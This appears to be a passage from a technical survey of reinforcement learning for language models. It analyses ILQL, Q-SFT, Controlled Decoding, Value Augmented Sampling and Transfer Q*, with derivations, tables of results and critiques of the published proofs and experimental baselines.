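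Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping is harder to scale to complex language. This is plausible because Monte Carlo regression trains the value of every token directly on the final result, whereas ILQL passes that result back through a chain of its own estimates, which is long in a conversation. The choice of $\tau$ may also have contributed. They used $\tau=0.99$ in the mazes and 0.7 everywhere else, so in the dialogues ILQL approximated the maximum much less closely and had less of the benefit that is supposed to justify bootstrapping.

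The results of these two studies are more favorable to offline reinforcement learning than their reputation suggests. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) cites both for the claim that offline reinforcement learning does not reliably outperform supervised fine-tuning in dialogue. In every row of LMRL Gym's results, ILQL beat fine-tuning on all the data, though by only 0.1 in chess. It also beat fine-tuning on the best data in nine of the ten rows. "Not reliably" is fair for negotiation, or if one requires a clear margin on every task, but the results do not show that supervised methods are better in general. They are stronger evidence against ILQL's extra components, because a plain regression on observed rewards did better than ILQL in conversation.

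Hong and colleagues offer two reasons for the disappointing results. Regression towards moving targets becomes unstable in large networks, and a new value head starts from random weights, so it discards the token probabilities learned in pre-training. They designed their own method, which has no added value head, in response to both problems.

### Multi-turn training in 2026

ILQL and Monte Carlo regression are still standard base algorithms for offline training on conversations. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) used both in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* to test BOOST, which adds conversations generated by the model itself to the training data. BOOST learns a weight for each conversation, real or generated, according to whether training on it improves the fit to a small set of real validation conversations. They tested GPT-2 on Twenty Questions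 and Car Dealer, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B on a simulated online shop. The models had to handle categories of objects, cars and products that were absent from their main training data. The low-data settings used about a tenth as many examples. Scores are averages over 64 trials in each task's own units, and higher is better.

| Data and task | Monte Carlo | ILQL | Monte Carlo + BOOST | ILQL + BOOST |
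|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, shop (Qwen) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Low, shop (Llama) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Low, Car Dealer | 26.73 | 27.22 | 40.92 | 34.91 |
| Low, Twenty Questions | 1.01 | 0.38 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| High, shop (Llama) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| High, Car Dealer | 32.27 | 35.33 | 41.42 | 37.36 |
| High, Twenty Questions | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.48 | 5.83 |

With plain training on the real data, ILQL leads in five of the seven settings, though in some by less than the margin of error. With BOOST, Monte Carlo regression leads in six. Neither algorithm is consistently better, and weighting the data usually changed the score more than switching algorithms did. ILQL appears to need more data on Twenty Questions, where it scored no higher than 0.53 in the low-data setting, even with BOOST. Verma and colleagues also describe a reduced ILQL whose formulas omit the conservatism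 term and the behaviour model in the extraction step, both of which Snell and colleagues relied on to keep untested tokens out of the text. Because they included no supervised baseline, their results don't show whether either algorithm beats careful imitation at the 8- or 9-billion-parameter scale.

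## Learning Q-values as token probabilities

A language model already produces one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a Q-function has to do the same. Q-SFT (Hong et al., ICLR 2025) uses this match by training the model's token probabilities to encode Q-values. Its loss is close to that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), hence the name.

### Two faults in added value heads

Hong and colleagues consider it a more important fault that a new head discards the pre-trained token probabilities. The head then has to learn from scratch, on a small dataset, that almost every token is useless at a given position. This affects only the values, since ILQL keeps a separate imitation model to propose sensible tokens.

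Squared-error regression is also unstable. Its updates are proportional to the gap between estimate and target, so one inflated target can cause a large change in the network, which then shifts the next round of targets. A cross-entropy loss, the kind used in pre-training, is more stable because its gradient with respect to a token's logit is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Hong and colleagues cite Farebrother and colleagues, who had already replaced squared error with a classification loss in value learning, though still with a new head.

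Q-SFT keeps bootstrapping, so its targets move as much as before. It changes only the loss that fits the network to them.

### The loss and its target

Training begins with three copies of the pre-trained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset turns the first into $\hat\mu$, an estimate of the behaviour policy. The second, $p_\theta$, learns the Q-values. The third, $\hat p$, is the target network for the second.

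Let $K$ be the vocabulary size. For a stored token $a$ in state $s$, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the target is

$$w(s,a) = r + \max_{a'}\frac{\hat p(a'|s')}{\hat\mu(a'|s')},$$

or simply $r$ if the text ends there. (Hong and colleagues also discount the second term.) The loss uses this target as a weight:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_D\Big[w(s,a)\log p_\theta(a|s) + \frac{1-w(s,a)}{K-1}\sum_{a'\neq a}\log p_\theta(a'|s)\Big].$$

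If $w=1$ everywhere, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A token with a lower target gets less of the weight, and the rest is split equally among all the other tokens.

The remainder preserves the absolute level of the values. Without it, the best probabilities would be proportional to $\mu w$ and would have to sum to 1, so they would be the same whether every token in a state is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

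### What the loss learns in one state

Fix a state and collect everything that multiplies $\log p(a)$. Token $a$ itself occurs with probability $\mu(a)$ and contributes its target. Every other token contributes its share of the remainder:

$$c(a) = \mu(a)\,w(a) + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a'\neq a}\mu(a')\,(1-w(a')).$$

These coefficients sum to 1. If all the targets lie between 0 and 1, the coefficients form a probability distribution, and the loss $-\sum_a c(a)\log p(a)$ is smallest when $p=c$. With a large vocabulary the second term is tiny, so for tokens that are common in the data

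$$p(a) \approx \mu(a)\,w(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p(a)}{\mu(a)}\approx w(a).$$

The learned probability is therefore the behaviour probability multiplied by the value. Dividing by the behaviour probability recovers the value, which is why the target contains a ratio. Pre-training already provides a rough estimate of the behaviour probability, so fine-tuning mainly has to learn the value.

In the two-token example from the first section, the data after B contain c with probability 0.1 and reward 1, and d with probability 0.9 and reward 0. We use GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and assume that $\mu$ is known exactly.

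| Second token after B | Behaviour probability | Target | Learned probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10002 | 1.0002 |
| d | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| each of the others | 0 | none | 0.000018 | undefined |

Among the tokens that occur in the data, the largest ratio is almost exactly 1, so B receives a target of 1, its true Q*. ILQL's expectile gave B only 0.21 at $\tau=0.7$ and 0.5 at $\tau=0.9$. After A, the reward is 0.6 whichever token comes second, so A's target is 0.6. The learned probabilities for the first token are 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

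Randomness in a user's replies does not bias the learned Q-values, because the loss is linear in the target. A token that sometimes leads to good replies and sometimes to bad ones is trained toward the average of their targets.

### The theorem and the gap in its proof

Hong and colleagues state their main theoretical result as a pair of bounds on the learned probability:

$$Q^*(s,a)\ \ge\ p_\theta(a|s)\ \ge\ \mu(a|s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

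The theorem requires the total reward to be at most 1, because a probability cannot represent a larger value. It also requires Q* to be at least $1/(K-1)$, which is about 0.00002 for GPT-2, because even a worthless token can receive that much of the remaining probability.

The bounds are very loose for rare tokens. If a token has a behaviour probability of 0.001 and a Q* of 0.9, its learned probability may lie anywhere between 0.0009 and 0.9. The one-state solution puts it at the bottom of that range. The probabilities in a state must sum to 1, so they can't all be close to Q* when several tokens have a Q* near 1. Hong and colleagues call the probabilities conservative estimates of Q*, but the estimate for this rare token is about a thousand times too low.

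The proof of the lower bound starts from the one-state solution. Dividing that solution by $\mu(a)$ gives the target plus a nonnegative remainder, so the ratio is at least the target. Applying this repeatedly from the end of the text shows that the ratio is at least Q*. For the upper bound, Hong and colleagues show that $p$ is at most $w$, and then replace $w$ with Q*. But $w$ contains the ratio from the next state, which can be larger than Q* by the first half of the proof, and the proof never bounds that ratio from above.

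The upper bound can fail even when both conditions of the theorem hold. Suppose the last token of a text has a reward of 0.1 whichever token it is, and the behaviour policy picks it uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Because all the tokens are alike, the learned probabilities are also uniform, and every ratio is 1. Every token in the previous state therefore has a target of 1, although its Q* is 0.1. If the behaviour policy picks one of these tokens 90% of the time, that token's learned probability is 0.9, nine times the supposed upper bound.

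The cause is general. Both $\hat p$ and $\hat\mu$ sum to 1 over the vocabulary, and so

$$\sum_a \hat\mu(a|s)\,\frac{\hat p(a|s)}{\hat\mu(a|s)} = 1.$$

The ratios average 1, so the largest is at least 1. Every target except the last is therefore at least $r+1$ before discounting, even if no continuation earns any reward. The maximum reflects rewards only if it excludes the tokens where the remainder has accumulated.

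Those tokens can also push the ratio far above 1. In the example, each token that never follows B has a learned probability of 0.000018. A neural network never estimates a behaviour probability as exactly zero, and if it assigns such a token $10^{-7}$, the ratio is about 180, which becomes the target for B instead of 1. A target above 1 makes the factor $1-w$ negative, and the loss may then have no minimum, because it keeps falling as the probabilities of other tokens approach zero. The problem of untested tokens from the previous section is worse here because the method divides by the behaviour probability, which is smallest for those tokens. The problem begins with tokens that occur around once in 50,000, where the remainder can add nearly 1 to the ratio.

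Sending the whole remainder to a dummy token that never appears in the text, and leaving that token out of the maximum, would restore the theorem. Every ratio would then equal its target, giving $p=\mu Q^*$ exactly, and both bounds would hold. Hong and colleagues use such a token when they introduce the idea, but for training they spread the remainder over the vocabulary as a form of regularisation. Their implementation appendix lists learning rates, discount factors, batch sizes and update schedules, but doesn't mention a cap on the ratio, a floor under $\hat\mu$ or a restriction of the maximum to observed tokens. Training still produced working policies, so either the code contains a safeguard that the paper omits or the networks stayed well away from the loss's theoretical minimum.

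The theory requires targets between 0 and 1, but Wordle and Twenty Questions give a reward of -1 for each wrong guess. Hong and colleagues note that rescaling the rewards doesn't change the best policy. However, multiplying by a positive number leaves negative rewards negative, so these games also need a constant added to the total reward, and the appendix doesn't describe this step.

### From learned probabilities to text

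To generate text, Q-SFT combines the imitation model with the learned probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s)\propto\hat\mu(a|s)\,e^{p_\theta(a|s)/\beta}.$$

Hong and colleagues justify this rule by the closed-form solution for a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy. That solution has $Q^*$ in the exponent, but $p_\theta$ is close to $\mu Q^*$, so the rule favours tokens that are both valuable and common. In the running example, the difference between $\mu Q^*$ and $Q^*$ is large enough to lower the reward. The next table assumes that training has found the correct targets, 0.6 for A and 1 for B. The first three values of $\beta$ are the ones Hong and colleagues used, converted to this notation: 1 for Twenty Questions, WebShop and ALFWorld, 0.25 for Wordle and 0.125 for chess.

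| Exponent | Probability of B | Probability of c after B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (behaviour policy) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| learned probability, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| learned probability, β = 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| learned probability, β = 0.125 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| learned probability, β = 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ratio, β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

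The target for B assumes that c will follow. But c is rare, so its exponent is small, and the policy chooses B more often while still usually following it with d. Only a very small $\beta$ fixes this. Using the ratio in the exponent would work much better here, but the ratio can be enormous for tokens absent from the data, and the policy would write nonsense. The learned probability is a safe exponent because it cannot exceed 1. At $\beta=1$ it changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7, so each choice stays close to imitation.

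The rule also sharpens the behaviour policy when tokens have equal value. If two tokens both have a value of 1 and the behaviour policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, then at $\beta=1$ Q-SFT gives the more common one a probability of 95%. Sampling from a fine-tuned model at a lower temperature has a similar effect and needs no value learning. Hong and colleagues don't compare Q-SFT with lower-temperature sampling, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over fine-tuning comes from the learned values.

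### Filtered and return-conditioned training

Two other methods also use rewards while keeping a supervised loss. Filtered behaviour cloning means fine-tuning on only the best data. It gives those texts a weight of 1 in the Q-SFT loss and discards the rest. Q-SFT also learns from the texts that filtering discards, because when a token's target is near 0, the loss puts almost all of the weight on the alternative tokens.

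The decision transformer is the best-known version of return-conditioned supervised learning, which keeps every text and labels it with its reward. Like filtering, this method favours replies that did well by luck. Suppose one reply earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, depending on the user's mood, while another always earns 0.8. A model conditioned on a reward of 1, or trained only on texts that earned 1, will always write the first reply and earn 0.5 on average. If the two replies each make up half the data, Q-SFT learns 0.25 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so it prefers the second.

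Hong and colleagues also emphasise that return-conditioned learning cannot in general combine the good part of one recorded path with the good part of another. They cite Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), who showed theoretically that such methods need stronger conditions on the data than value-based methods do to find the best policy. For text, the advantage of value-based methods, including ILQL, depends on the network treating similar conversations alike.

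The experiments do not test these arguments. The only supervised baseline is fine-tuning on all the data. This favors Q-SFT, since fine-tuning on the best data did much better at Twenty Questions in LMRL Gym. The decision transformer had also done as well as ILQL, or better, in the dialogue study by Sodhi and colleagues.

*VLM Q-Learning* (2025) fine-tunes vision-language models on stored actions but masks those that a learned value function predicts will lower the final reward. It can therefore keep the good moves from a failed attempt, but it brings back a second token output head, which Q-SFT was designed to avoid. Other weighting schemes need no Q-function. One, *Importance Weighted Supervised Fine Tuning (iw-SFT)* by emmyqin, adjusts each example's weight during training so that the supervised loss becomes a tighter bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

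### Experiments with GPT-2 and LLaVA

Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, on three LMRL Gym games and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the reward measures how closely the purchase matches a request. They used LLaVA-1.6 for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with text and images. Both models were small or old even in 2024. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4V on ALFWorld and GPT-3.5 on the other tasks to reason before each action, a technique called ReAct.

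| Task | Prompted larger model | Fine-tuning, all data | Earlier value-based method | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | -13.2 | -17.3 | -14.2 (ILQL) | -13.1 |
| Wordle | -4.96 | -3.81 | -2.08 (ILQL) | -2.11 |
| Chess | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 (ILQL) | 0.15 |
| WebShop | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 (offline ArCHer) | 0.63 |
| ALFWorld, mean of six task types | 20.7% | 13.7% | 9.5% (ILQL) | 22.0% |
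| Robot, picking up an object | none | 44% | 92% (Q-transformer) | 94% |
| Robot, placing it near a target | none | 32% | 68% (Q-transformer) | 64% |

Twenty Questions is the best test of the method on language. GPT-3.5 generated the dataset of 100,000 conversations, which cover 158 possible objects and have an average score of -17.3. Fine-tuning also averaged -17.3. Q-SFT needed about four fewer questions per game than fine-tuning and one fewer than ILQL. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, Monte Carlo regression on observed rewards, which had beaten ILQL on this game in LMRL Gym.

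On WebShop, the baseline was an offline version of ArCHer, a hierarchical method that learns the value of whole turns and trains the choice of tokens within each turn. Hong and colleagues chose it because it had done best on this task in earlier work. The scores come from 100 held-out instructions and are reported without error margins. Q-SFT's lead of 0.06 over ArCHer may be real, but its lead of 0.03 over the prompted GPT-3.5 is hard to distinguish from chance.

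In ALFWorld, Q-SFT's advantage is concentrated in the harder task types. It succeeded in 19% of cleaning tasks and 18% of cooling tasks, while fine-tuning succeeded in none and ILQL in 0% and 2%. On the simplest type, picking up an object and putting it somewhere, Q-SFT succeeded in 39% of tasks and fine-tuning in 38%. But the prompted GPT-3.5 agent that generated the training data had succeeded in 34% of its attempts overall. Unless that agent's mix of tasks was much easier, Q-SFT did not match its performance. Q-SFT also did not match its training data in chess, where the recorded players averaged 0.21.

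The results across tasks give some support to the claim about pre-training, although the tasks also differ in many other ways. In Wordle, chess and robotics, Hong and colleagues started every network from random weights because the inputs are so unlike ordinary language. Q-SFT tied with ILQL in Wordle, did better than it in chess, and did about as well as Q-transformer, a method designed for robot control, on the two robot tasks. With pre-trained weights, Q-SFT did better than the earlier value-based method every time.

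Hong and colleagues ran a more direct test on Twenty Questions with only 10% of the data, reasoning that pre-trained knowledge should matter most when data are scarce. They trained Q-SFT and ILQL on GPT-2 medium and on versions about two and five times larger. Q-SFT scored significantly higher than ILQL on the larger models, as expected if it retains more pre-trained knowledge. But the two methods also differ in their loss, target and extraction rule, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the gain. Training Q-SFT from random weights would have isolated the effect of pre-training, and fitting the same probabilities by squared error would have isolated that of the loss.

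Hong and colleagues used discount factors of 0.95 for Twenty Questions and 0.9 for WebShop. If these apply to every token, as in the paper's definitions, a reward 50 tokens away counts for 8% of its size in Twenty Questions and 0.5% in WebShop. That would leave little of the long-range planning that is supposed to distinguish value-based methods.

### What later work kept

No other group appears to have published a replication of Q-SFT, and no direct successor trains a model with the same ratio in the target. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still listed value-based methods for language models as largely unexplored.

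Hong, Dragan and Levine, who introduced Q-SFT, soon returned to the squared-error and expectile losses of implicit Q-learning in *Planning without Search* (2025). Their value function is a network with two hidden layers that takes embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) as input and estimates how likely a proposed strategy is to lead to a given outcome. A frozen GPT-4 then uses these estimates to revise its plan. Q-SFT could not have been used with GPT-4 because it needs access to the model's weights, which the developers of the largest models don't provide. Using such a small network also avoids the instability of training a large one by regression.

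A few months later, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, argued that a single number gives a language model too little feedback, and trained a critic that writes its evaluations in words. This critic also learns by bootstrapping, from its own descriptions of what will happen next. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method won 26.0% of Twenty Questions games, against 18.4% for GRPO. Q-SFT was not among the baselines, and its own Twenty Questions results are not comparable because they came from a game with far fewer possible objects and were not scored by win rate. A numerical critic fitted to observed rewards predicted the outcomes of customer-service tasks better than the written one, explaining 41% of the variance against 33% on retail requests, which weakens the paper's case against numerical values.

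Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) avoid bootstrapping in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, citing Q-SFT when they describe bootstrapped training of language models as expensive and potentially unstable. They use logged conversations to fit a Q-function that predicts the rewards following a whole reply. They then use this Q-function as the reward for GRPO, deploy the new policy and collect the next batch of conversations. Each round estimates the value of the current policy instead of Q*, so the target contains no maximum. They avoid estimating Q* from a fixed dataset because repeated policy improvement soon leads to replies that the data do not cover.

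*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) presents the method most similar to Q-SFT. It also stores values in a language model's existing output logits and trains them by cross-entropy. But it reserves a few logits for the value of the whole state, so the same logit doesn't have to represent both a value and a token's probability. The training target is the final reward, with no bootstrapping and no ratio. The model also reads up to 31 other answers to the same problem with their rewards, which show what a good answer looks like and how the policy tends to behave. This cut the squared error of mid-solution value estimates from 0.29 to 0.12.

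Manvi and colleagues then used the difference in value between successive states as the only training signal for PPO, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1,024 new solutions. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 9.5% to 29.3%, compared with 19.0% for GRPO. The same procedure with an ordinary value function reached only 11.5%, so the larger gain came from better value estimates. The method learns the value of the current policy and uses it only during training, and they tested it on a single model with right-or-wrong rewards. They group Q-SFT with methods that supervised baselines often beat in language tasks, but the two evaluations they cite are from 2023, before Q-SFT existed, and so cover only its predecessors.

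## Approximating the optimal Q-function with another model's values

Learning Q* from stored texts is hard because the texts rarely show how the best possible policy would have continued. A popular shortcut is to measure how well some existing model continues instead. To value a token $a$ after a text $s$, let a model $\pi$ finish the text $n$ times from $sa$, and average the rewards:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x,y_i).$$

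Each completion $y_i$ is a rollout, and the average approaches $Q^\pi(s,a)$ as $n$ grows. The formula contains no maximum and no bootstrapping, so the estimate isn't biased upward. But $Q^\pi$ never exceeds Q*, because the average completion can't be better than the best one, and it falls far below Q* wherever $\pi$ tends to continue a good start badly. This gap affects steering because it usually varies between candidate tokens, and steering depends only on the differences between their values.

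### Controlled Decoding

Sampling completions for every candidate token is slow, so Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a network called the prefix scorer to predict the average reward if the frozen reference model completes an unfinished text. They write this average as $V^*$, although the star usually marks an optimum. In the notation used here it is $V^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$.

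They trained the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE takes its name from FUDGE, a 2021 method that steers text with a classifier for unfinished sentences. The reference model writes a response, the reward function scores it, and the scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix $s_t$ of the response:

$$\frac12\sum_t\big(V_\theta(s_t)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

This is Monte Carlo regression with the reference model as the behaviour policy. Mudgal and colleagues proved that its gradient is correct on average and that training converges, under conditions that a deep network may not satisfy.

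CD-Q bootstraps instead. Its target for an unfinished text is the scorer's own average over the next token,

$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,V_\theta(sa),$$

and for a finished text it is the actual reward. Despite its name, CD-Q is not Q-learning, which has a maximum where CD-Q has an average. An overrated token that the reference model would hardly ever write therefore has little effect on the target. The texts can come from any writer, because the reference model's probabilities do the averaging, but training needs those probabilities at every position.

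During generation, the scorer can steer one token at a time:

$$\pi(a|s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{V_\theta(sa)/\beta}.$$

It can also steer in blocks. The reference model writes $K$ continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the scorer picks the best one, and the process repeats from there. This resembles best-of-$K$ sampling, in which the model writes $K$ complete responses and the reward function picks one, but with blocks a user can start reading after 32 tokens instead of waiting for all $K$ responses.

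Mudgal and colleagues tested both versions on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model that was also the starting point for the scorer. When the reward was the length of the response, block-wise CD-Q with $K=6$ matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. It needs fewer samples because it chooses among six blocks repeatedly, and a few successive choices search far more than six combinations. Token-wise steering also produced longer responses at a given KL divergence than PPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

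Length is an exact reward and probably an easy one to predict. With a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise steering hardly improved on the other methods. Block-wise steering helped substantially but did not match best-of-$K$, and the same was true on summaries. On held-out pairs of responses, the scorer agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. These responses were finished, so the scorer only had to reproduce the reward, and it may well have been less accurate on half-written ones. Shorter blocks also gave worse results. Token-wise steering uses the scorer at every step, which gives its errors more chances to affect the text. In a later test, from 2026, Controlled Decoding failed on Llama 3.

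The scorer transferred to other models. Without retraining, it steered two larger PaLM 2 models about as well as best-of-$K$ did. On a model already trained with DPO, it needed only 8 candidates per block to reach a result that took 32 on the original model.

Scorers for different rewards can also be added together. Mudgal and colleagues combined a helpfulness scorer with a length penalty to stop responses from getting longer, though this made them somewhat less helpful. Adding the scores is exact in principle, because the same model finishes the text whatever the reward, so the average of the summed rewards equals the sum of their averages. The sum would not be exact for Q*, since the best completion for one reward may be a poor one for another.

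### Value Augmented Sampling

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They also sample responses from the frozen reference model, train a separate value network on the rewards, and add the scaled values to the model's log-probabilities. Their training target differs slightly because it blends the final reward with the network's own estimates at later positions, a procedure called TD(λ). At λ = 1, the target is only the final reward, which gives plain regression. They mostly used λ = 0.95.

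Their network scores one extended text $sa$ at a time, so scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be far too slow. They score only the 20 most likely tokens under the reference model and give every other token the average of those 20 values. Without that average, the results were considerably worse. If the values are negative, for example, merely being scored makes a token less likely relative to the unscored ones.

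If the value network is as large as the language model, each generated token requires about 21 passes through a network of that size. Best-of-128 requires at least 128, roughly six times as many. A head that returns all the Q-values at once would need even less compute, and Han and colleagues tried several. Rare tokens received arbitrary values because the data hardly contained them. Averaging over the whole vocabulary to form the training target, as CD-Q does, worked much worse than using only the token that actually came next. So errors on rare tokens can degrade results even when the target doesn't take a maximum over tokens. Splitting the Q-value into a state value and an advantage helped, but no version matched the network that scores extended texts.

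The main experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters. In summarization, Value Augmented Sampling won 60% of comparisons against PPO and 49% against best-of-128, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three measures of quality. In dialogue, it won 55% of GPT-4's comparisons against DPO. PPO was a weak baseline in dialogue because it remained unstable after trials of more than 20 hyperparameter settings.

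More accurate value estimates also led to higher reward in these experiments. When Han and colleagues enlarged the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the squared error on held-out values fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the average reward of the steered model rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

Because the language model stays frozen, the method can also steer a model whose weights are secret. OpenAI's API returned GPT-3.5's five most likely next tokens, and a value network with 1 billion parameters re-ranked them. The success rate on a task that required calling a property-search tool rose from 62.8% to 84.5% with one worked example in the prompt.

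### Why the reference model's values are not Q*

Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling both present their sampling rules as optimal, but they learn $Q^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which is neither Q* nor soft Q*.

Mudgal and colleagues prove optimality for an objective that they acknowledge is more restrictive than the usual one. It weighs the expected reward against the divergence of the next token alone and assumes that the reference model writes all later tokens. In practice the steered model writes those tokens too, so the assumption holds only at the last step.

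Han and colleagues claim more, namely that the rule solves the full KL-constrained problem. Their derivation begins with a correct identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

They then choose the probabilities at each step separately, treating the rest of the sum as fixed. But each token determines which states come next, and therefore which advantages the new policy can still obtain. Because they ignore this effect, the exponent contains the reference model's Q. It would contain soft Q* if they included both the effect and the later KL penalties.

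In the two-token example from the first section, using the reference model's values steered the choice away from the better opening, B, and at $\beta=0.1$ earned a quarter less penalised reward than soft Q*. Zhou and colleagues also identify soft Q* as the correct exponent and support this with a tree-shaped counterexample and a direct comparison with Controlled Decoding, both covered in the next section.

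Han and colleagues justify their approximation by assuming that the model needs only a small change. The assumption is reasonable if the penalty is strong, because soft Q* approaches the reference model's Q as $\beta$ grows. In the example, the two values of B are close at $\beta=1$ but far apart at $\beta=0.1$.

The shortcut may also work better in practice. The reference model doesn't change during training, so its values are a fixed target and comparatively easy to learn. A good estimate of them may steer generation better than a bad estimate of the optimal Q-function. When Han and colleagues adapted ILQL, which aims at the unpenalised optimum, to generate its own training data, it scored below Value Augmented Sampling.

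### Letting an aligned model finish the text

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, kept the rollouts but changed the model that writes them. Developers have released many aligned models, often trained with DPO, and such a model is more likely to turn a promising opening into a good response. Call it $\pi_{\mathrm{al}}$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty in its training. If its training reward is also the target reward, Chakraborty and colleagues call the procedure direct transfer. They estimate the value of a token by the aligned model's average reward and sample from

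$$\pi(a|s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{al}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^{\pi_{\mathrm{al}}}(s,a)/\beta_{\mathrm{d}}},$$

where $\beta_{\mathrm{d}}$ is a separate penalty strength for decoding. This is the rule from Controlled Decoding with the aligned model in place of the reference model, both as the base and as the source of the values.

The result is still the value of one particular model, so the name Transfer Q* promises too much. But it is closer to Q*. Suppose the aligned model is exactly optimal for its penalty $\beta$. Soft Q* is then its average reward minus the later KL charges. The average reward alone must therefore lie between soft Q* and Q*. In the two-token example, where A is worth 0.60 and Q* gives B a value of 1, the estimate for B depends heavily on how strongly the penalty held the aligned model back:

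| Model that finishes the text after B | Its average reward | soft Q* at the same β |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | none |
| Aligned model, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Aligned model, β = 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Aligned model, β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Only a model aligned with $\beta$ below about 0.38 ranks B above A.

An optimal aligned model would already solve the KL-regularised problem, and steering it further would only weaken the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{d}}=1$, steering raises the expected reward in the example from 0.938 to 0.956, but the penalised reward falls slightly, from 0.717 to 0.716. Transfer Q* can improve the penalised reward only if training has left the aligned model short of the optimum, as it usually does in practice.

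Often the available model was aligned to some other reward, $r_{\mathrm{al}}$. Indirect transfer corrects for this with importance weights, which make rollouts from one model stand in for rollouts from another. The closed-form solution gives the model that would be optimal for the target reward $r$:

$$\pi_r(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{al}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{al}}(x,y))/\beta}.$$

Each rollout is therefore weighted by the exponential factor. The correction is exact on average but can be very noisy, because a few rollouts with large factors can dominate the average. At $\beta=0.1$, a rollout whose target reward is 0.3 above its old reward has a factor of about 20, and one whose target reward is 0.3 below has a factor of about 0.05.

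The weights also require a normalising constant for each candidate token. Estimating it takes several rollouts, but the published algorithm draws only one per candidate and includes no step for computing the constant. Estimating the constant from that single rollout would make every weight 1, which would remove the correction.

### The suboptimality bound

For direct transfer, Chakraborty and colleagues bound how far the steered model's expected reward falls below that of the best possible policy:

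$$V^*(x)-V^{\pi}(x)\ \le\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta_{\mathrm{d}}\,h(x).$$

Here $\rho^*$ is the distribution of responses under the best policy. The term $h(x)$ is the total divergence between the steered model's token probabilities and the aligned model's, averaged over the steered model's responses.

The proof has two steps. First, an exactly aligned model has a penalised reward at least as high as that of any other policy, including the best one. Its plain reward can therefore fall short of the maximum by at most $\beta$ times the best policy's divergence, which gives the main term. Second, steering with exact values raises the reward by at least $\beta_{\mathrm{d}}h$. By the same argument, Controlled Decoding with exact values never does worse than the reference model. In the two-token example, the guaranteed increase is 0.067 and the actual increase is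 0.253.

The main term does not depend on steering. It bounds the aligned model's shortfall before any rollout, and it is very large for ordinary text. Suppose that one response is the best and that the reference model writes it with probability $10^{-20}$. The divergence is then $\ln 10^{20}\approx 46$, and at $\beta=0.1$ the main term is about 4.6. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the shortfall cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless. It remains useless after subtracting $\beta_{\mathrm{d}}h$, because the guaranteed increase cannot exceed 1 either, which leaves at least 3.6. A probability of $10^{-20}$ is not unusual, since a 100-token response reaches it if each token has a probability of about 0.63.

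The bound is informative when many responses are equally good and the reference model often produces one of them. If 30% of its responses get the top reward, the best policy can produce only those responses, in their original proportions. The divergence is then 1.2, and the main term is 0.12. A smaller $\beta$ also tightens the bound, but only by assuming an aligned model that is already closer to the maximum.

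A companion result shows that the steered model's divergence from the reference model is at most $(1/\beta+T/\beta_{\mathrm{d}})\,r_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. For 500 tokens, with $\beta=0.1$, $\beta_{\mathrm{d}}=1$ and $r_{\max}=1$, this limit is 510. A model that always wrote the same response, one to which the reference model assigns probability $10^{-20}$, would have a divergence of only 46.

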